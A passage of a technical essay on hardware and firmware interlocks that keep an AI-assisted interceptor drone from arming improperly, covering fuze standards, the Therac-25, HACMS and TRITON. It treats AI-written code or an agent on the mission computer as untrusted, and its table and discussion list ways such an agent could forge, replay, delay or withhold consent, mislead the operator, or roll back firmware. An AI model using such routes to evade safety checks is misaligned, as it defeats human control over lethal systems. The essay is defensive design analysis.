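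The 2011 version of the manual allows memory that stores each bit as an electric charge, as flash memory does, under certain conditions. *Digital Device Architecture and the Safe Use of Flash Devices in Munitions* (Katz, Flowers and Bergevin, 2017) reported that fuzed munitions already used flash and that its use would increase. Charge can leak away over the years, so the fuze has to check the memory before relying on it. The manual calls for a check at least as rigorous as CRC16, which reduces the stored contents to a 16-bit number. A separate part with no other function compares the result with the correct value.

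CRC16 has 65,536 possible results, so a random error has roughly a 1 in 65,536 chance of going unnoticed. It is almost useless against a deliberate change, because anyone who can rewrite the memory can also adjust a few bits until the result matches. CRC16 was not designed to resist this kind of adjustment, as the hash function in a digital signature is. The safety feature therefore resists deliberate change only if nobody can write to the memory. Designers must also disable all the chip's programming and testing functions, and this requirement is especially important to anyone worried about AI.

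Other rules in the manual limit the damage from a mistake. Each safety feature should use the simplest chip that can do the job. If all of the safety features rely on logic chips, at least two must use different kinds, and the designer has to keep their logic physically separate. Where practical, one feature should use plain electronic components with no programmable logic. Power should reach the safety circuits as late as possible, because an electronic fuze without power is safe.

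These rules are valuable but do not cover everything an AI could do. If the manufacturer used two dissimilar chips in the interceptor, but the same coding assistant wrote the logic for both from the same misreading of rule 1, both chips would contain the same mistake. The manual does require manufacturers to document and control their development tools, and to build exactly the documented design with no later "optimizations". An AI assistant that writes chip logic is arguably a development tool under that rule, though the manual predates such assistants. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list AI among the technologies affecting the standards, and a revision of JOTP-051 is under way, so the working group may address this.

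Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* says the ban on reprogramming protects against hacking, because a fuze processor that nobody can reprogram is not vulnerable through external programming interfaces. This is a manufacturer's claim about its own type of product, but the reasoning is sound for a finished fuze. It does not cover a flaw that entered the design before the factory made the chip.

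### How much two locks are worth

Suppose that each of the interceptor's two locks fails once in 1,000 drones. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

That meets the strictest limit in the table, and neither lock needs to be especially reliable. Redington uses the same rule of multiplication to explain why fuze safety depends on two independent environments.

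But some failures have a shared cause. Both locks might contain a batch of bad metal, or corrode in the same damp warehouse. Engineers call these common-cause failures. In a standard approximation, β is the share of each lock's failures that come from a cause affecting both, and p is the failure rate of one lock. The chance that both fail is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the probability that both locks are faulty is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. This is about a hundred times higher than it would be for independent locks, because a tenth of the failures have a shared cause. If the military stored 50,000 interceptors, it could expect about five with both locks faulty, whereas with independent locks it would most likely have none.

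A third lock with the same weakness would barely help, since the shared cause would disable it too. Reducing β would help more, which is why the standards call for different physical events and dissimilar parts. But β would have to fall to about 0.001 to bring the pair's failure probability within a factor of two of one in a million.

According to Redington, guidance from the Army's fuze safety review board puts the failure probability for software and microprocessor logic at around 100 percent in these calculations. An analyst can then skip analyzing the software path, provided that independent hardware with a low failure rate also has to fail before anything dangerous happens. For the interceptor, the calculation would assume that the mission computer always tries to arm the warhead at the worst moment. If both locks still block arming, the result stays at one in a million.

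This convention suits AI-written code well because nobody has to estimate how often a coding assistant makes mistakes or whether an agent might misbehave. It is also a strong reason to keep the mission computer out of rule 1 completely. If the computer could open even one lock, the calculation would have to use a failure rate near 100 percent for that lock, and the pair would be only as good as the other lock, which has a failure rate of one in 1,000.

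### Why the numbers leave out deliberate changes

The figures of one in a million and one in 10,000 both describe random failures, in which a part breaks or an accident happens at some average rate. They don't measure the chance of a deliberate change. Someone who wants both locks open will look for a single way to open both, and if they find it, β for that attack is 1.

Random failures are scattered, so a rate of one in a million means that nearly every interceptor is fine. But a bad update reaches the whole fleet, so the failure rate might rise from zero to 100 percent in a day, and years of safe service would have given no warning.

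Engineers have little data for estimating the probability of an attack, and any estimate would change whenever the attacker improved, so it is more useful to identify the routes an attacker could take to the locks. An attacker could reach a spring lock only through physical access to the drone, but could compromise a chip that nobody can reprogram through the design office, the factory or the supply chain. MIL-STD-1316F makes its safety and arming requirements mandatory but refers to guidance on cybersecurity and counterfeit electronics only as advice.

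### Strong links, weak links and permissive action links

Nuclear weapon designers used one set of devices to guard against accidents and another to guard against deliberate misuse. *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous revision of the fuze standard, excludes nuclear weapons, which have their own safety rules.

One accident that influenced those rules happened in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of its two hydrogen bombs went through much of the sequence of a real drop, including opening its parachute. The breakup had reproduced many of the physical events that the bomb's sensors were built to detect. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

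In 1968 the Pentagon limited the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Sandia responded by combining strong links with weak links. A strong link is a sturdy switch built to keep electrical energy away from the parts that set off the weapon, even in a crash or fire. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate, and it is built to fail early under the same conditions. In a fire, the weak link should stop working before the strong link gives way, so the weapon can no longer detonate.

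The strong link closes only when it receives the unique arming signal, a long pattern of pulses that damaged wiring is extremely unlikely to produce by chance. The signal is meant to prevent accidents, so it works even if the pattern is public, but it would not stop software that had the pattern and a connection to the strong link.

Permissive action links were meant to prevent unauthorized use. President Kennedy ordered them for US nuclear weapons in NATO in 1962, amid concern that an ally, a rogue officer or a thief might fire one without the president's approval. The link blocks arming until someone enters the correct code, which must stay secret. It does not replace protection against accidents or stop a person who has been given the code.

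The interceptor needs both kinds of protection. Rule 1 mostly guards against accidents, so the standard fuze methods suit it, and building it without software also gives strong protection against malicious updates. Rule 2, the operator's consent, is closer to a permissive action link. A distinctive radio pattern would keep interference from registering as consent, but an AI that had received the pattern once could replay it.

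### What happened when software replaced hardware interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, is the best-known case of a manufacturer replacing hardware interlocks with software. It treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired a far more intense electron beam at a metal target. If that beam came on without the target in place, the patient could get a massive overdose.

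The radiation therapy machines that preceded the Therac-25 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. The Therac-25 relied much more on its software, some of which came from those earlier models. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's investigation, published in 1993, traced accidents to at least two software errors. In one, an operator who quickly corrected the treatment type on the screen could leave the machine with a mixture of old and new settings. In another, a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass caused the software to skip a safety check.

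The earlier Therac-20 had the first of these software errors too, but the error caused no known overdoses there because the hardware shut the machine down. The Therac-25 relied on its software to prevent overdoses.

The manufacturer's safety analysis was also badly wrong. Its fault tree put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and Leveson and Turner could find no justification for such figures. Had the designers followed the Army's convention of setting the probability of software failure near 100 percent, they would have had to ask what else protected the patient from the beam. After the accidents, the manufacturer added independent hardware protection.

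People made the Therac-25's errors by accident, so the case is weak evidence about how often AI-written code would be dangerous. It does show how designers can remove a hardware interlock for sensible reasons. Software is cheaper than hardware and easier to change, and after years of safe operation the hardware can look redundant even though it has been preventing accidents. An interceptor program under pressure to cut cost and weight could make the same argument for removing its spring lock.

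### What sensors and locks cannot express

This method works for conditions that have a clear physical effect and never need to change. Rule 1 fits well, with some compromise over how to measure distance. But the locks detect only that the drone has been launched and has climbed, not whether the launch was intentional. Once the drone has armed, they also do not stop it from flying back over the crew.

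Springs and switches cannot store rule 3's map or tell a person from a drone, as rule 4 requires.

Rule 2 comes closest to fitting this approach but falls short because radio signals carry no physical sign of who sent them. The interceptor has to reject forged or recorded consent signals by checking a code that changes each time, and enforce the ten-second limit by tracking each signal's age. Both tasks need some computation, though far less than the mission computer performs, and must run where the mission computer's software cannot reach.

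## Running the remaining checks on a separate safety processor

Rule 2, which requires an operator's consent within the last ten seconds, needs a small program that the mission computer's software cannot change. This program usually runs on a safety processor, a separate, simple chip that only enforces the interlock.

### How the two computers divide the work

The arming circuit contains a switch that only the safety processor can close. The mission computer determines when to arm the warhead and sends a request to the safety processor, which checks the conditions and either closes the switch or leaves it open. No wire runs from the mission computer to the switch, and the switch opens by itself if the safety processor loses power. The fuze's physical locks for rule 1 stay in place, so the safety processor can add a condition for arming but cannot remove one.

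The Army's convention of treating software as almost certain to fail also applies to the safety processor's program. Rule 2 therefore adds protection, but the crew's safety before launch should not depend on it.

The two computers need separate memory, power and clocks, for different reasons:

- If they shared memory, a bug in the camera software could overwrite the number that sets the ten-second limit.
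- If the mission computer controlled the safety processor's power, it could restart the chip at a chosen moment and perhaps wipe its record of the consent messages it had already accepted.
- A processor measures time by counting the ticks of a clock. If the mission computer supplied the ticks and slowed them to a tenth of the normal rate, ten seconds would become 100.

The mission computer and the safety processor still have to communicate, but the line between them carries only four kinds of message, each with a fixed length. The mission computer can pass on a consent message, ask to arm, or ask to return to a safe state, and the safety processor can report its status. No message can read memory, change a setting or load a program, and the safety processor discards anything it does not recognize. The short list of messages also keeps the parser small. The parser turns incoming data into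 a form the program can use, and according to *HACMS*, a case study from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, buggy parsers are responsible for a significant fraction of successful attacks.

### One consent message, step by step

Before launch, a cable in the launch box connects the operator's console directly to the safety processor. The two devices set a shared flight number and reset their clocks to zero. The console holds a signing key, and the safety processor holds only the matching public numbers. The signing key is separate from the one the manufacturer uses to sign software updates.

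Suppose that the operator presses the consent button 400 seconds later.

1. The console writes a short message with the drone's number (27), the flight number (3), a counter that goes up by one with each message (now 5) and an expiry time (410 seconds).
2. The console signs the message and transmits it.
3. The drone's radio hands the message to the mission computer, which forwards it to the safety processor.
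4. The safety processor checks the length and format, the signature, and the drone and flight numbers. It then checks that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted and that its own clock has not reached 410.
5. If everything passes, it records the counter and treats the consent as valid until 410. If a request to arm arrives before then, and the other conditions hold, it closes the switch.

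The signature stops the mission computer from inventing a message or altering a real one. The expiry time stops it from saving a message for later. The counter stops it from reusing a message before it expires. For example, if the drone arms and then returns to a safe state at 404 seconds, the mission computer cannot present message 5 again to rearm it. The drone and flight numbers stop it from using consent meant for a different interceptor or for an earlier flight, whose clocks also started at zero.

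The expiry time also fixes a weakness in rule 2, which counts ten seconds from when the signal arrives. A mission computer could hold a message for an hour, deliver it, and still get the full ten seconds. Counting from the button press prevents this. The two clocks don't need to be especially accurate. If each gains or loses up to 50 parts per million, they can differ by at most 2 × 1,200 × 0.00005 = 0.12 seconds over a twenty-minute flight.

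The console needs the same care as the drone. If it is a tablet that also runs maps, messaging and an AI assistant, software on the tablet might sign a consent message when nobody has pressed anything. The signing key and the consent button should be in their own small device, with the button wired to the chip that signs.

### What a compromised mission computer can still do

The safety processor limits how far an AI-written update, or an agent running on the mission computer, can get in trying to arm the warhead improperly, provided that the processor's own program and the console are sound.

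| What the mission computer tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Forge or alter a consent message | Fails, because it does not have the signing key |
| Replay a message after it expires | Fails, because the safety processor keeps its own time |
| Use consent meant for another drone or flight | Fails, because the signed numbers do not match |
| Withhold a message | Works, and the warhead stays inert |
| Delay a message | Works until the message expires |
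| Mislead the operator into consenting | Works |

Withholding consent protects bystanders but could leave the airbase undefended. A separate radio receiver wired to the safety processor would let the radio signal bypass the mission computer. The receiver would add some weight, and an enemy could still jam the signal.

Delaying the operator's consent message can be dangerous. Suppose the operator consents at 400 seconds, realizes at 403 that the target is a friendly helicopter, and sends a cancellation. The mission computer can discard the cancellation, deliver the original consent, and arm the warhead at 409. One solution is to make the operator hold down the consent button. The console then sends a new message every half second, each valid for two seconds, so releasing the button ends consent within two seconds whatever the mission computer does. However, a brief loss of radio contact would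 also end consent. If the warhead has already armed, releasing the button helps only if the safety processor reopens the switch when consent runs out and the fuze can return to a safe state.

The hardest problem is that the mission computer could mislead the operator, because it processes the video the operator sees. It could send old footage or label a helicopter as an attack drone. The operator would then give genuine consent, and every check would pass. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a similar limit in a high-security drone autopilot. Its checks block malformed and unauthenticated messages, but a properly formed message can still do harm if the protocol allows it. Adding the target's position to the signed message would help only if the safety processor could independently determine where the drone was heading. An easier partial remedy is to show the operator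 the airbase's own radar picture next to the drone's video, so that misleading the operator would require falsifying both.

### Run-time assurance

The safety processor is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted component monitors a complex, untrusted one and overrides it when necessary. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Simplex as having a high-performance controller that engineers may not have fully verified, a monitor that checks for imminent violations of a safety limit, a backup controller known to be safe, and a switch between the two controllers. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch, but not the high-performance controller.

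This makes the method attractive for AI, since nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced control systems. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on military jets also works this way, without machine learning. It predicts the aircraft's path, and if the path ends in the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

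The interceptor's arming switch is easy to handle because the backup action, leaving the switch open, is always possible. Controlling movement is harder because the interceptor needs room to stop. If it flies toward the edge of its fenced area at 40 meters per second and can brake at 8 meters per second squared, it needs 40² ÷ (2 × 8) = 100 meters to stop, so the monitor must start braking at least 100 meters before the fence.

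Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a more refined version called Guardrails. It starts from a function h, which measures how far the aircraft is from breaking a limit and is negative once the aircraft has broken it. Many times a second, the software predicts what would happen if the backup maneuver began immediately. It takes the smallest value of h along that predicted path, and also checks that the maneuver would end in a state that the aircraft can safely maintain. Call the result m, for margin. The aircraft then follows a blend of two commands:

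command = (1 − λ) × (pilot's command) + λ × (backup command), where λ = e^(−β × max(0, m)).

The constant β sets how sharply the backup takes over. If β is 0.05 per meter, a margin of 100 meters gives λ = 0.007, so the pilot has almost complete control. At 20 meters λ is 0.37, and at zero it is 1, so the backup has full control. Blending avoids the jolt of a switch and lets the aircraft fly close to its limits. But the guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the aircraft, and this study's model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

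### Flight tests on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test autonomous flight software. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on it in fourteen scenarios over five flights. A pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, which included a fence and an altitude band between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. All fourteen scenarios succeeded, but in the g-force test the aircraft briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because it took a moment to respond to the corrected command. Designers should therefore set such limits slightly inside the point where the danger begins.

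A human flew the aircraft in those tests. There is less evidence for supervising a neural network in the same way. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a simulation in which a neural network flew a model of the X-62A toward another aircraft and run-time assurance had to provide the evasive maneuver.

In the latest results, from April 2026, an AI agent used infrared sensor data to fly the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In a parallel program that month, the school tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users (U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The Air Force's announcement does not report how often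 the rules had to intervene, so it is weak evidence of how well they work. A human safety pilot also rides on every test flight (New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*), whereas the interceptor has no pilot on board to take over.

The flights tested whether an override works but not whether it resists tampering. In the 2024 tests, the pilot tried to break the limits by moving the stick. Nobody rewrote the Guardrails software or gave it a false altitude, although it received the aircraft's position and speed through another module in the same control system. An earlier safety analysis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), assumed that no adversary would interfere with the planned flight test. An interceptor's designer cannot assume this, because the untrusted software itself may interfere.

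### The HACMS program

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program tested tampering. Its researchers used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what its specification requires, usually with proofs that a computer can check. Its test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots.

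*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that when the program began, a red team of security experts hired to attack the vehicles had six weeks with them and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over the controls.

The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software. They proved that the new software would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that it would eventually act on any valid message that reached it. The interceptor's safety processor needs both properties when it handles consent messages. The red team got another six weeks, again with all the source code and design documents, and could not break in.

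The second phase is closer to the interceptor's situation. The researchers gave the quadcopter two processors, one to control flight and one to handle the mission and communications. The mission computer ran seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. seL4 divided the computer into two partitions, one for the verified, security-critical code and one for ordinary Linux software that processed camera images. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way.

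This time the red team began inside the Linux partition with root access, which let it run any code there. After six weeks it had not escaped from the partition or disrupted either vehicle's flight. During one attack on the flying quadcopter, the camera software stopped working, but the drone kept flying normally. DARPA says the team later repeated the helicopter test in flight with two test pilots on board, and the attack failed again.

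In the final phase, the researchers added a verified geofence that could override the rest of the software. In a demonstration, neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera delivered with malware installed could make the helicopter leave its permitted area. This is the most encouraging result for the interceptor, because both attacks came through people or parts that the operator would normally trust, as a bad AI-written update would.

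DARPA says that nobody has successfully hacked the system to this day. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the program with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but says that vulnerabilities remained. One air vehicle broke its geofence because the written specification did not match what the designers wanted. Communications remained vulnerable because much of communications security was out of scope. Some users misunderstood what the tools had proved. The red team also found a replay attack by hand, and later showed that its analysis software could find it too. Both accounts may be true, since the partition could have held even though the systems had other flaws, but the red team's findings are a reason not to cite HACMS as proof that such vehicles are unhackable.

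The geofence failure is especially relevant to AI-written software. A proof checker gives the same result whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so formal methods suit AI-written software well. But if the AI that wrote the code also writes the specification and gets it wrong, the checker will confirm that the code matches the wrong specification. People still have to read the specification for rule 2 and agree that it matches what they intend.

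### What the proofs assume

The main proof for the seL4 kernel shows that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code behave exactly as specified. The proof is about 480,000 lines long. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took another eleven. The interceptor's safety program should be far smaller than a kernel, so a full proof might be practical, but the work involved is a reason to keep the program simple.

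According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof leaves out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. It assumes that the hardware works as advertised and that certain low-level functions, handwritten in assembly language, are correct. HACMS also assumed correct hardware and attackers without physical access.

Assumptions like these sometimes fail. Fisher and colleagues describe a 2011 study that used randomly generated programs to test a range of C compilers, the tools that turn source code into something a processor can run. It found bugs even in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Those bugs were in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover and in the proof's description of the hardware. The study found no bugs in CompCert of the kind that the proof ruled out, although it found them in every other compiler it tested.

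### Separation by software and by hardware

Although seL4 held up well, the main reason to put the interceptor's interlock on a second chip is the way the manufacturer updates the drone. Running the interlock in its own partition on the mission computer would save weight, money and wiring, but the kernel is part of that computer's software, so a signed update could replace it. The HACMS red team controlled one partition but could not ship a new kernel, whereas a coding assistant at the interceptor's manufacturer might be able to. The seL4 proof would not cover the replacement kernel.

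| | Partition on the mission computer | Separate safety processor |
|---|---|---|
| What has to work | The kernel, its startup code, and the shared processor and memory | The safety processor, its small program and the wiring |
| Effect of a mission computer update | May replace the kernel that enforces the separation | None, if the line carries no programming commands |
| Shared hardware faults | One fault can affect both programs | Much less likely, with separate memory, power and clocks |
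| Cost | Little extra hardware, but a large proof to maintain | An extra chip, more wiring and more weight |

Shared memory hardware is another concern. Since 2014, researchers have shown that by rapidly accessing neighboring memory, a program can sometimes flip bits in memory it has no permission to write, so the hardware can't be assumed to work as advertised. Giving the safety processor its own memory chip prevents software on other processors from flipping its bits this way.

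Partitioning the mission computer is still useful when a separate chip runs the remaining checks. A kernel like seL4 could isolate the radio software from the AI, so that a misbehaving AI could not withhold or delay consent messages. The design would then depend on the kernel for availability and on the separate chip for safety. This division seems sensible because the warhead stays inert if the kernel fails.

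### TRITON and the key left in program mode

A separate processor protects an interlock only if nobody can reprogram the processor from the computers it is supposed to guard against. In 2017, attackers reprogrammed the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These small, reliable computers work independently of the plant's normal controls and shut equipment down when they detect a danger such as overheating. The malware, known as TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan, targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes it to a Russian government research institute.

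The controllers had a physical key switch that, in the "run" position, prevented anyone from loading new programs. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by an industrial security company, found that someone had left the switch in "program" mode while the plant was operating. The attackers reached the safety system through the plant's office and industrial networks and sent new code to its controllers. According to ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis, the programming protocol required no authentication, so a controller set to accept programs would take them from almost any machine that could reach it.

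Once the attackers had installed their code, they could send it commands with the key switch in any position, so turning the key back would not have undone the attack. The controller's permanent copy of its firmware was in memory that nobody could alter, but the controller ran a copy in working memory, and the attackers changed that one. An interlock designer who protects only the stored copy could leave the running copy open to the same attack. The interceptor's safety processor should run its program directly from protected memory and never execute data that arrives over the line.

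The redundancy in each controller did not protect it either. Its three processor modules ran the same logic and voted on the result, but their votes would match if all three ran the same malicious program.

The plant shut down safely in August 2017, partly through luck. The FBI says that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, which several controllers detected, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. Without those bugs, the attackers might have kept control of the safety system while they worked on the rest of the plant. ICS-CERT points out that disabling the safety system does not by itself make a healthy plant dangerous, so an attacker would also have to disrupt the plant. This is less reassuring for the interceptor, because a compromised mission computer that could also reprogram the safety processor could both disable the safety checks and cause the dangerous action.

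TRITON is a single case, and its human attackers had a lot of time and skill, but the weakness they used was ordinary. Dragos notes that many operators connect safety controllers to the same network as everything else because it saves wiring and makes the data easier to use. An interceptor program could create a similar connection for similar reasons, for example by letting the mission computer pass firmware updates to the safety processor so that technicians need only one cable.

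Better authentication would only partly fix this. Later Triconex models require a digital certificate for programming, but ICS-CERT warned that an attacker who controlled the engineers' workstation could use the certificates stored there. The FBI recommends auditing the keys regularly and sounding an alarm whenever a switch is in program mode. These measures make sense for a plant with staff on site, but no one can check the switches on thousands of interceptors in sealed boxes. The mission computer's line should carry no programming commands, so that changing the safety processor's program requires opening the drone and connecting to the chip directly.

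## Locking the safety processor's firmware

Removing programming commands from the mission computer's line closes one way into the safety processor. But the type of memory that stores the program enforcing rule 2 also determines who can change the program later and what it takes to correct a mistake.

### From wired logic to ordinary flash

The most permanent way to build the rule is to wire it into the chip instead of writing it as a program. The designer expresses the rule as logic gates, the small circuits that compute AND, OR and NOT, and the chip factory connects them in metal. Every correction therefore requires a new chip design. Rule 2 can be wired this way, but the circuit would be complicated because the rule needs a clock, a counter and a signature check.

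Read-only memory (ROM) stores an ordinary program as ones and zeros that the factory builds into the chip's structure. The processor can read them but has no circuit for changing them.

One-time programmable memory leaves the chip factory blank. The drone's manufacturer then writes each bit once, either by burning through a tiny connection (a fuse) or by using a high voltage to create one (an antifuse). Some logic chips use antifuses to set their wiring, so a manufacturer can permanently fix a custom circuit without ordering a custom chip. Designers need to check how a part stores its bits, because some parts sold as one-time programmable store them as electric charge, which can leak as it does in flash.

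Each bit in one-time programmable memory can be written once, so bits that nobody has written yet can still change. Suppose the manufacturer stores rule 2's limit of ten seconds as 00001010. A later write could turn any of the zeros into ones and raise the limit to as much as 255 seconds. The 150 meters in rule 1, if a chip stored it, would be 10010110, and a later write could only increase it, which is the safe direction. One remedy is to store each number beside a copy with every bit flipped, which for ten seconds is 11110101. If someone turns a zero in the number into a one, the corresponding bit in the copy is already a one and cannot go back, so the two bits are now the same. The safety processor checks each pair of bits before using the number and leaves the arming switch open if any pair matches. Many chips also have a lock bit that blocks all further writing.

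Flash memory is rewritable, but many flash chips have a write-protect pin that blocks writing while the circuit holds it at a fixed voltage. The designer can wire the pin permanently to that voltage or run it through a switch inside the drone's case. On many chips the pin works only with a setting inside the chip, so the designer also has to make sure software cannot clear the setting.

Firmware is easiest to change when only software protects the flash memory and a program on the device decides whether to accept a new version. Phones work this way, and so does the interceptor's mission computer. *Asset*, a guide to PC firmware, warns that an attacker can modify unlocked memory directly or send a malicious update to a device that does not authenticate updates.

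| Storage | Who could change it after the drone leaves the factory | How to repair a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wired logic | Nobody, short of physically altering or replacing the chip | Design a new chip and fit it |
| ROM | Nobody, short of physically altering or replacing the chip | Order chips with a corrected program and fit them |
| One-time programmable memory | Anyone who can reach the programming connection, but only by writing unused bits, and only if nobody has locked them | Program a blank chip and fit it |
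| Flash with hardware write protection | Anyone who opens the case, releases the protection and reaches the programming connection | Do the same and load a corrected program |
| Flash guarded only by software | Anyone who can get an update signed, or who finds a flaw in the checking program | Send out an update |

### Secure boot from the hardware root of trust

Because flash memory can change, a device that relies on it should check its contents at every startup. Secure boot does this, beginning with a hardware root of trust. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft (Regenscheid, 2017), notes that nothing else can detect a root of trust's misbehavior. Vendors therefore typically make the root of trust immutable or verify every change to it in advance.

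On the interceptor's mission computer, secure boot could work as follows:

1. Power comes on, and the processor starts running code in ROM. No other code can run first.
2. The ROM code copies the first updatable program, the bootloader, from flash into memory inside the chip.
3. It computes the fingerprint of that copy and checks the manufacturer's signature using a public number stored in fuses.
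4. It compares the bootloader's version number with the oldest version that the fuses allow.
5. If both checks pass, it starts the bootloader, which checks the operating system in the same way. The operating system then checks the flight software and the recognition model.
6. If a check fails, it tries a backup copy or stops.

The ROM code has to copy the bootloader before checking it, because if it checked the bootloader in flash and then loaded it, something could swap the file in between. Mistakes like this are common even in specialist code. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) studied 34 known security bugs in the core firmware of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data center chips. Fifteen involved either this kind of gap between checking and using, or faulty or missing checks on signatures, identity or permission.

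Fuses take up space, so a chip may store only a fingerprint of the public number, perhaps 256 bits instead of 3,000. The update then carries the full number, and the chip checks that number's fingerprint against the stored one before using the number. Regenscheid's draft also calls for a way to recover if someone steals the signing key, since a thief could otherwise sign harmful firmware for every device that accepts the key.

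OpenTitan, a security chip used in Chromebooks, divides its secure boot chain between the chip maker and the device owner. Its ROM checks the next boot stage against the chip maker's public keys, which are stored in one-time programmable memory. That stage then checks the device owner's firmware and limits what that firmware can access. A weapon could use the same structure to keep a manufacturer's navigation code from accessing settings that belong to the government.

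### Blocking the return of old versions

A signature does not expire. If update 11 contained a bug that let a consent message work twice, and update 12 fixed it, an agent that could not forge a signature might reinstall update 11, whose signature would still be valid.

The fuses in step 4 prevent this. The chip can burn one fuse each time the manufacturer wants to rule out all older versions, and the count of burned fuses can't go down. With seventeen updates a year for twenty years, the mission computer would need 340 fuses if every update raised the minimum allowed version. Raising it only after a safety fix would use far fewer, and would let the crew return to an older version when a new one turns out to be worse, which happens often enough to matter. Regenscheid suggests that deliberately returning to an older version might require someone to be physically present.

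The count has to be stored inside the chip. Many PCs keep an encrypted record of failed PIN attempts on a separate flash chip, and encryption does not stop anyone from restoring an older copy. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* describes how researchers at TU Berlin reset such records, cutting the worst-case time to guess a six-digit PIN from about 19 years to 20 days. Some of the machines had flash chips with counters designed to prevent this, and the researchers got around those too. Every version of the attack required physical access.

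### Attestation

Secure boot controls whether a device starts, while attestation lets another machine check what the device is running. In the interceptor, the operator's console could request attestation over the launch-box cable.

MacDonald and colleagues describe a method called DICE, in which each chip has its own device secret. At startup, the ROM code computes the fingerprint of the firmware and mixes it with that secret:

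derived secret = f(device secret, fingerprint of the firmware)

The chip makes its reporting key from the derived secret. The console sends a random number, and the chip returns a report that contains the random number and the firmware's fingerprint, signed with the reporting key. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. If somebody has changed the firmware, its fingerprint is different, so the chip derives a different key and the console rejects the signature. This protection depends on the ROM code hiding the device secret before the firmware starts.

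Attestation identifies firmware but does not check whether it is safe. If a harmful AI-written change went through the manufacturer's normal process, the harmful version's fingerprint would be on the console's approved list. The fingerprint is also taken at startup, so it would not reveal a program that someone later altered in working memory, as the TRITON attackers did. Attestation is most useful for catching a drone that missed an update or a safety processor that somebody replaced.

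### Protecting, detecting and recovering

Regenscheid's draft divides firmware security into three parts, which NIST kept in the final version of May 2018. *Protection* keeps code and critical data from unauthorized change, *detection* discovers corruption, and *recovery* restores a good copy. According to *Signed Recovery*, another part of the PC firmware guide, signed updates provide protection in a PC, a check at startup provides detection, and a recovery program prevents a permanent denial of service. The guidelines are a useful checklist for weapon programs but do not bind them, because NIST's rules apply to national security systems only if the responsible officials approve.

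Automatic recovery matters less for the safety processor than the other duties. NIST was worried about attacks that leave computers unable to start, and a PC that will not start is useless. But if the safety processor will not start, the arming switch stays open and the crew launches another drone. Recovery would therefore gain little, and it would require a spare copy of the program and something able to write it, which the lock is supposed to eliminate. Regenscheid allows a device that detects corruption but cannot repair it to alert the user or stop the system from starting.

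The draft also covers devices that are too simple to check their own updates and rely on a more capable device, called a host, to check them. The interceptor's designer should rule out the mission computer, the obvious host, because the safety processor would then depend on the software it supervises.

The draft accepts unambiguous physical presence as authorization for updates without a signature check. This excludes remote consoles and any signal that malware could imitate. A switch inside the case that connects directly to the chip would therefore qualify, but a confirmation button on the mission computer's screen would not. The draft warns that a rogue administrator with physical access could abuse such a mechanism, so a weapon would need other protection against insiders.

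### Failures that software could reach

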